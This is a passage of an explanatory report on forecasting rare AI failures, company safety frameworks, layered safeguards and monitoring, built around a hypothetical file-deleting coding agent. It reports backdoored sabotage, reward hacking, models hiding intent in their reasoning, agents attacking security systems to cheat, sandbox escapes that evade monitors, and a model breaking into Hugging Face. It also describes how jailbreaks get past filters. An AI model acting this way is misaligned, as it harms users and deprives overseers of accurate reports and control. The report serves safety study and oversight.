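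These methods require the model's weights, so the company that makes the coding agent could use them, but an outside auditor with ordinary customer access could not. The company would also need a disposable computer, because it would be deliberately making the agent delete files. Schwarzer and Niekum avoid importance sampling partly because causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

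Long tasks are even harder because an answer's weight is the product of a ratio for every word. Over thousands of commands, small differences between the two versions compound and the weights become erratic. Angell's team tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They propose an extension to longer conversations but have not tried it.

### Searching for rare prompts

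Importance sampling, as Angell's team use it, finds rare answers to a known prompt. When the prompt itself is rare, researchers can search for it in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the model's replies to their prompts. They send 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 with the worst results, and make variations on these that are at least as bad. They then keep the worst tenth of the new group and repeat the process. Each stage reaches prompts ten times rarer than the last.

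They used this to look for replies longer than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which waste money and computing time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they went through three stages, each keeping one-tenth of the prompts, and about a third of the final group produced replies that long. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33 gives about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, the rate was about 1.3%.

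These rates are for prompts made of word fragments drawn at random, with a small language model supplying the vocabulary, so they are not the rates that customers would see. When the researchers switched to a different small model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues reasonably present the numbers as a way to compare models under the same conditions. Their method also needs failures that come in degrees, such as replies that are too long, so that the search can work towards the worst ones. Because a deletion either happens or doesn't, the company would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came to one, such as how many folders outside the task it opened. The search will miss any deletions that come without such a warning.

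The search can miss even rarer events entirely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as zero. This error is dangerous because it can make a model look safe to a safety team. Two other methods, which use the model's internal activity, avoided the zeros. One tended to overestimate, while the other had less bias but was more likely to underestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how much harm an underestimate could do. For a failure that could destroy a customer's only copy of something, the company should prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

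### Failures that no forecast reaches

All these methods start with a behaviour that somebody has named, so none of them could have forecast calculator hacking before someone noticed it.

Forecasts also fail when a model shows no sign of the rare failure on common inputs. An attacker might secretly train a model to sabotage code whenever a certain phrase appears. On every other input, its probability of sabotage could be near zero, so the ten highest scores would give no sign of the danger. Importance sampling would help only if somebody happened to include the phrase, and a staged search would have no near-misses to follow.

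Like replays, the estimates depend on the grader's sensitivity. Angell and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, if capable enough, could do harm that the grader does not recognise. Evaluation awareness can also distort the estimates.

Finally, p describes only the model. Engineers can often estimate from ordinary records how likely the snapshot program is to fail, but they cannot simply multiply that probability by p, because the two failures may share a cause. For example, if a full disk stops the snapshots and also prompts customers to ask for more free space, the deletion and the missing backup will tend to happen together.

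## What must be in place before a model is released?

Even with a forecast of one deletion in a million tasks, the coding agent's developer must decide how many deletions are too many before deciding whether to release it. A team that waits for the result before setting that limit will be tempted to call the result good enough. Frontier developers therefore write some of their decisions down in advance, as rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will release it only with those safeguards". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

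The coding agent's developer could make it a rule to release the agent only with tight permissions and snapshots if it can change files outside its project folder. The developer would also specify in the rule who decides whether to release, perhaps the chief executive on the advice of the head of safety, and which test result would stop the release, such as a snapshot failing to restore.

The trigger is usually an ability, because abilities are easier to establish than failure rates. A model that writes one working attack program in a test has the ability to do so, whereas measuring a one-in-a-million failure takes millions of tasks. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, since the testers may not have tried hard enough. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several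 attempts.

### Three company frameworks

The frameworks cover only extreme harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists threats to human existence and the destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deleted photographs would not trigger these frameworks or Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), so the company would have to write its own rule for them.

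| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Two levels of help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, and for misalignment and automated research |
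| What they trigger | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Safeguards, and a safety case for review |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| What stops a release | A judgement that the benefits do not justify the risk; a promised delay in two situations | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that reviewers find inadequate |

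Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company split this commitment into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses and the rest carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development.

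Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when Anthropic cannot yet make a strong case that its model is safe, but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. Neither covers the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

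In exchange, Anthropic has tightened its rules on disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and indicate where it has removed material. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic loosened one disclosure rule by promising the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

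OpenAI's changes in 2025 also strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objected that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so it is hard for outsiders to show that OpenAI has broken the rule. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

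OpenAI said in August 2026 that its framework no longer fitted the models it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In places, it already does more than the framework requires. For example, it now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and this monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

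Google DeepMind's latest revision mostly tightens its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, approves of a second set of capability levels and a stricter security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

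Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold of being able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but Anthropic could not rule it out, though it had done so for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under its stronger standard, ASL-3, which meant filters on conversations about such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the weaker standard.

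A safety margin allows for the possibility that a measurement is wrong. It makes sense when omitting needed safeguards would cost far more than adding unneeded ones. Suppose extra safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth adding if the chance that it is dangerous is above 0.5%, so waiting for proof of danger would be a poor policy.

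However, the margin applied to the threshold, and Anthropic had just narrowed the standard. Eight days before the release, it decided that its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would hardly change the risk. That is plausible, but the argument would have been more convincing some months earlier, when no release depended on it.

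OpenAI used a margin for GPT-6 Astra, tightening its controls before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

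Developers would like to express safety margins as numbers. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests with enough margin to cover a model scaled up sixfold. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to show this and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates. By February 2026 it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which is close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed it.

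### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on known attacks, but attackers will try others.

Training can also teach a model to stay within its permissions, which matters more for the coding agent. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both ran without the usual safeguards, so the test measured the models' own behaviour, although Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

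Filters are separate models that check what users send and what the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, tested the kind of filters Anthropic later used for Opus 4. Of about 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks, 86% worked on an unfiltered model and 4.4% on a filtered one. The filters made the model refuse only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, but increased computing use by about 24%. People can invent attacks that a fixed list doesn't include, and four participants in a later public challenge got past the filters at every level.

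Anthropic has since automated much of this attacking. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built a system to search for jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with what outsiders found for rewards between April and September 2026. It concluded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' combined efforts. A developer that can do this can test every new version before release. But Anthropic built the filters, ran the automated attacks and judged the results itself, and the system and the outsiders may have missed the same weaknesses.

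Account checks adjust the safeguards to the user. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It gives no figure for how often it judges accounts correctly, and the check can do little to stop someone with a clean record. The check also would not protect the coding agent's customers, who are honest users with disorganized disks.

Tiered access reserves the most dangerous abilities for approved users. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get access later. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. The argument for tiered access is good because defenders need abilities that attackers also want. There is little direct evidence that it works, since few people can say which attacks would have happened if everyone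 had had access.

A staged release gives the model to a few customers before the rest. If the company releasing the coding agent started with 1% of its expected use, the agent would do 10,000 tasks a day. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 tasks would show up about ten times on the first day, and the company could fix it before many people were hurt. A deletion that happens once in a million tasks would have only a 13% chance of occurring in two weeks. Staging is good at catching common faults that the tests missed. For rare faults, it mainly limits how many customers are exposed while the company prepares to respond.

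### How layers combine

No safeguard is perfect, so developers use several, an approach called defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using it throughout a model's life, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. The approach gives less protection if the safeguards fail on the same cases.

Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three, or 10 in 10,000. Now suppose a shared flaw lets 2% of harmful requests, or 200 in 10,000, through every layer. Each layer still misses 10% in total, so it misses about 8.2% of the other 9,800. If those mistakes are independent, about five of the 9,800 get past all three layers. The total is about 205, roughly twenty times as many as without the shared flaw.

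| Layers, each missing 10% | Harmful requests missed by all |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, sharing a 2% flaw | 2.05% |
| Four, all sharing the flaw | 2.00% |
| Three sharing the flaw, and a fourth independent of them | 0.2% |

A fourth layer that misses the same harmful requests as the first three adds almost nothing, while one that fails independently stops nine-tenths of the requests that get past them. To tell the two apart, the developer has to send the same harmful requests through all the layers and count how many get past every one, because either kind of layer would catch 90% when tested separately.

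Layers of safeguards are likely to share flaws when developers build them from similar models or train them on the same examples. For the coding agent, refusal training, a filter and a second model that checks commands might all misclassify "old_project" as disposable. A file permission does not depend on interpreting the name, so it would probably fail on different tasks.

Adding a second safeguard does not always add a second layer of protection. Anthropic's 2024 plans described a cheap model that would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the stronger model never receives the conversations the cheap one misses. If each model misses 10% of the harmful conversations it receives, the pair misses 19%, more than either would miss alone.

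Adding safeguards also increases the number of false alarms. If three safeguards each wrongly stop 1% of harmless tasks, together they will stop nearly 3%, or almost 30,000 of the coding agent's tasks every day. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that has little to do with cybersecurity.

A misjudged capability threshold can be the worst flaw that safeguards share, since it may leave several of them switched off at once. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, which would mean it already had good enough safeguards but had not applied them to this model.

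### A safety case for the coding agent

Developers can combine the forecasts, tests and safeguards in a safety case, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

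The coding agent's case might start from the claim that, at a million tasks a day, customers will permanently lose files less than once in ten years. Four premises would support this claim.

| Premise | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete files outside its task at most once in a million tasks | Replays and statistical forecasts | The tests lack a rare kind of folder |
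| Permissions block 99% of those attempts | Engineers try thousands of forbidden commands | Customers give the agent the whole disk |
| Snapshots restore the files in 99.9% of the remaining cases | Trial restores on the company's computers | The disk is full, so there is no snapshot |
| No other way of losing files matters much | Two separate hazard analyses | Both teams left a program out of their diagrams |

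At 365 million tasks a year, the agent would make 365 attempts. Three or four would get past the permissions, and the snapshots would fail to reverse one of those about once every 270 years. The case would still hold if its first premise, the forecast, were ten times too low.

The premise about snapshots is the weakest. The 99.9% result may be accurate for the computers the company tested, which had plenty of free space, but customers often turn to the agent when their disks are too full for a snapshot. If there is no snapshot in one-fifth of the cases that get past the permissions, a customer will permanently lose files about every 16 months.

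The company could make this premise much safer by storing snapshots elsewhere and refusing to start a task until it has confirmed a complete copy, and it could make that check a condition of release. The main practical benefit of writing the argument out is that a reviewer who disputes the snapshot figure can ask for a particular test, which would be hard to do if they had read only that the agent has "multiple layers of protection". The fourth premise is harder to improve because nobody can reliably estimate how much both teams missed.

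### Can companies be trusted to set their own thresholds?

A company that writes a threshold, tests its own model against it and can revise it has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If a measure of models' effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

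Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has been hard to define. In August it reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

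METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Still, 1.97 is too close to 2 for anyone to be confident, and Anthropic had treated similar doubt about Opus 4 as a reason to act. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

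Having crossed the threshold, Anthropic must improve its security, keep fuller records of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it does not have to stop. Under the older policy, a company without the right safeguards would have had to pause, which gave it a strong reason to find that it had not crossed the threshold. The current policy may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed, which is a real advantage, but one that comes from requiring less of the company.

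Close readers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy disagree about whether the company broke its word when it revised the policy in February. An employee's personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that many people relied on the promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a company can keep the right to change its rules and still give people the impression that it won't. The change also matters beyond Anthropic because such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes.

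The frameworks have had some effect, though. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back a larger run until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's release, losing time in a competitive market. A fixed threshold would also have drawbacks, since developers have repeatedly found that their early definitions measured the wrong thing.

Anthropic says that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. Amodei's proposed law would partly achieve this. Until then, companies could apply any loosened threshold only to models they have not yet begun to test. They could still correct a bad threshold, but would be much less tempted to loosen one in order to release a particular model. Under this rule, Anthropic's change to its security standard could not have applied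 to Opus 4.

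## How can monitoring reveal failures that nobody anticipated?

A safety case can cover only the failures that somebody thought of. To find the rest, a developer has to watch what the model does, and can start long before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The Institute wants monitoring to catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, so this approach fits the coding agent, which deletes photographs by mistake.

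### What developers watch

The Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things to watch: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems. Developers can also watch what the model produces and how customers use it. For the coding agent, the main signals might look like this:

| Signal | What it might reveal | What it can miss |
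|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent opens a folder outside its task | Why it did so |
| Outputs | The agent reports a backup that does not appear in the log | A subtle security hole in the code |
| Written reasoning | The agent takes family photographs for leftovers | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Internal activity | A pattern that usually accompanies deception | Behaviour for which researchers know no pattern |
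| Usage | Customers start giving the agent the whole disk | A fault that affects one customer |

The usual monitor is another AI model that reads the agent's commands, its reasoning or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked much better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. The monitor can be weaker than the agent. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by the more capable o3-mini.

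METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors in training, evaluation and deployment. In training, a monitor might detect a coding agent deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute added real-time monitoring to its own tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. After release, monitoring also lets a developer check its forecasts against real failure rates.

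Monitoring may matter most at present for AI systems used inside AI companies. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working there, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share the agent's blind spots. The paper calls for independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test specific claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every internal use.

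### Searching without a list

A monitor that looks only for deletions will not report an agent that lies about backups. The company could instead ask the monitor whether the agent did anything the customer would object to. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives some reason to hope this would work, since it still gave high ratings to most of the severe cases of a type of misbehaviour after researchers removed that type from its instructions.

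The company can also watch for signs of failure without knowing the cause. A customer who restores a snapshot has usually found something wrong, whether the agent misread a folder name or broke a program in a way no engineer anticipated. If restores double in a week, someone should review the tasks that came before them.

Reading a random sample of tasks is the least biased way to search for failures but, like a small test, it finds only common ones. If a deletion happens once in a million tasks, a team that reads 1,000 tasks a week has a 0.1% chance of seeing it each week.

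### Leading indicators for agents

A leading indicator has to change before the harm occurs, whereas a count of lost files changes only afterward. An alarm that goes off as an agent issues a delete command is too late to be a leading indicator, even if it is never wrong. The title of *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a paper on alarms that monitor a language model's output piece by piece, refers to this difference.

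*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers twelve candidate measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In one of the failures that prompted the work, an AI assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, which resembles the invented company's problem.

Researchers measured consistency by running each task five times. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures how predictable the agent is, not how well it performs. Four successes out of five score 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models tested, including recent ones.

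The researchers also tested whether an agent's stated confidence was higher on tasks it completed than on tasks it failed. If it is, the company could send low-confidence work to a person. Recent models were generally better at making this distinction on a set of customer-service tasks, but not on research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent's confidence is therefore weak evidence that it completed a task. The study did not examine whether any of the twelve measures gets worse before real incidents, so they are still only candidate warning signs.

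*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of agents whose tools return unreliable information, provides more direct evidence. In the study, a simple statistical model could predict which tasks would later fail, including tasks it had not seen. The model used only information visible after an agent's first use of a tool, such as how many words the question, the search query and the result had in common, and whether the agent expressed uncertainty. But failed tasks are much more common than serious accidents, and so much easier to predict.

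*SafetyDrift* (2026) deals with harm more directly. In its example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches a database, reads customers' emails and comes across personal details, but no single step is obviously malicious. The researchers use an absorbing Markov chain to estimate how close such an agent is to a violation. In this kind of model, a system moves between states with fixed probabilities until it enters one it cannot leave.

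Suppose that each time the coding agent takes a step outside its task folder, it has a 1% chance of deleting something there, a 19% chance of returning to the folder and an 80% chance of doing neither. The agent will eventually either delete something or return, and the chance that it deletes something first is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If it strays in one task in 50,000, it will cause one deletion per million tasks on average.

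Strays would then be 20 times as common as deletions, so the company could learn from them 20 times as fast, and could pause the agent before any files disappeared. But the method ignores why the agent strayed, although an agent that a customer sent to look for old files is in a different situation from one that strayed by mistake. The method also needs enough past deletions to estimate the 1%, and a company with one deletion a day would take a month to collect 30.

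### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor reads 10 million conversations, of which 100 contain a real failure. It catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

When failures are rare, a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless cases will produce far more false alarms than detections of real failures. This is called the base-rate problem, and improving the monitor's sensitivity does almost nothing to solve it.

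| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| First monitor, then an independent check that keeps 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| First monitor, used only on the riskiest 1% of conversations, which contain 80 of the failures | 72 | 100 | 42% |

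Reviewing every alarm from the first monitor, at five minutes each, would take people about 840 hours. If the 10 million conversations were a day's traffic, that would be a full day's work for 105 people, most of whom would find one real failure or none. After a few weeks, many reviewers would probably dismiss alarms without reading them properly. If they overlooked one in five of the real failures the monitor flagged, only 72 of the original 100 would reach anyone able to fix them.

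A second check makes the work manageable if its mistakes differ from the first monitor's, but it also means missing more failures. Narrowing the search works just as well when the company knows which conversations are risky, and a leading indicator such as straying outside the task folder can help identify them. But a failure that nobody anticipated may well occur in the 99% of conversations the monitor no longer reads, so the company should also keep reading a random sample.

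Software can handle many alarms without a person. If the monitor flags a possible deletion, software can hold the command and take a new snapshot, so a false alarm only makes the customer wait briefly. The company can save its reviewers for alarms where the automatic response would be disruptive, such as closing an account, or where the harm would be permanent.

The total number of alarms can also be informative when nobody can tell which ones are true. Chance alone would make a daily total of 10,000 vary by about 100. A rise of 300 would therefore deserve attention, and would appear if real failures increased from 100 a day to about 430. In practice the threshold has to be higher, because a school holiday or a new feature can also change the total. The total can reveal a bad update that affects hundreds of people, but not a handful of extra deletions.

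### The privacy cost

Each of those 10,000 false alarms also means that a stranger may read a conversation in which nothing went wrong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The coding agent's logs are almost as private, since they may contain passwords, file names and unpublished work.

A more accurate monitor therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour. In the example, searching only the riskiest conversations would miss 18 failures that the wider search catches, but would spare about 9,900 people an unnecessary review. The narrower search is probably better if the failures are made-up facts, and worse if they are instructions for a biological weapon.

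Searching for unknown failures makes the conflict worse, because the company has to keep records without knowing which ones it will need. It cannot investigate a security hole discovered six months later if it erases logs after 30 days, but keeping everything creates an archive that thieves may try to steal and a court may order the company to hand over.

Counts are a partial solution. Without storing anyone's files, the company can record how often permissions block a delete command or customers restore a snapshot. But when a count jumps, somebody has to find the cause, and removing identifying information may remove the details that explain it. For example, a reviewer who cannot see that the folder was called "old_project" may never work out why the agent deleted it.

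Letting customers refuse monitoring is fairer to them but leaves gaps, especially if customers with the most sensitive work refuse. These gaps are another reason to monitor heavily during testing and internal use. Employees deserve privacy too, but the company can tell them what it records, and the agent is mostly handling the company's own files. After release, the company could have software read most logs, show reviewers only the steps it flags, and keep a record of who looked at what.

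### Google's accidental experiment

A developer that finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning will be tempted to train the model not to write such plans. Google once did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the model's use of words connected with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

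If the run began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, the number the model openly mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. A team that counted only the mentioned hacks would report a 10% drop in hacking, although the total had risen to 126.

One small run cannot establish how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but an earlier, deliberate experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI added a monitor of the models' reasoning to the training objective. Light pressure produced more capable and better aligned agents. Under stronger pressure, the models learned to hide their intent, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The early success makes the method dangerous, because a developer could easily stop checking once it seems to work.

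Google has since given the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. However, a developer can still do so by accident. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the Mythos model's reasoning to the program that scored its training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed for a long time. Developers could guard against such errors with little effort by adding an automatic check that stops a training run whenever the scoring program receives any reasoning.

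The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that rewarding good reasoning steps during training may improve safety, and that future research could find this worth some loss of monitorability. A developer who tries this should at least count the model's bad actions without relying on what the model writes about them.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

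Models' written reasoning may become less informative even if no developer ever penalises it again. The Institute's primer, citing *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Loss of Oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. For example, future models might reason inside their internal state instead of in text, or store memories in a form people cannot read. The experts disagreed about whether reasoning without text will become dominant.

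In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to figures from the paper given by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

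The Institute also instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. A monitor with access only to the models' actions checked for escapes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

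These tests measure what models can do when instructed, so they do not show how often a model would do it unprompted. They still matter, because a developer who argues that a monitor would catch misbehaviour is making a claim about what the model can do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training helps models to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

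How much a developer loses without access to a model's reasoning depends on the failure. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a floor, which works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. A command that deletes a customer's photographs is obvious, so the coding agent's company could still catch most deletions without the reasoning. It would find it much harder to catch an agent that deliberately writes slightly insecure code, because each action resembles ordinary work and the reasoning may contain the only evidence of intent.

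## How does an incident change the controls on the next model?

Monitoring tells a developer that something has gone wrong. Before the next model can be any safer, people have to find out why and change something. Suppose the coding agent has just deleted a customer's photographs. The company would then have six things to do:

1. Contain the failure. The duty engineer pauses the agent for every customer.
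2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the agent's commands, reasoning and instructions before the system overwrites them.
3. Find the contributing causes. The agent misread a folder name, an update had changed how it reads names, and the disk was too full for a snapshot.
4. Turn the failure into a test. Engineers build practice disks with folders called "old_project".
5. Change a control. The agent now refuses to start without a complete snapshot.
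6. Check that the change works, on the practice disks and on others like them.

The fourth step makes a rare failure easier to study. Because the agent deletes such folders one time in ten, 29 practice disks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. The same chance would take about three million ordinary tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do all this in 2026 after one of its own tests went wrong.

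### The July 2026 incident

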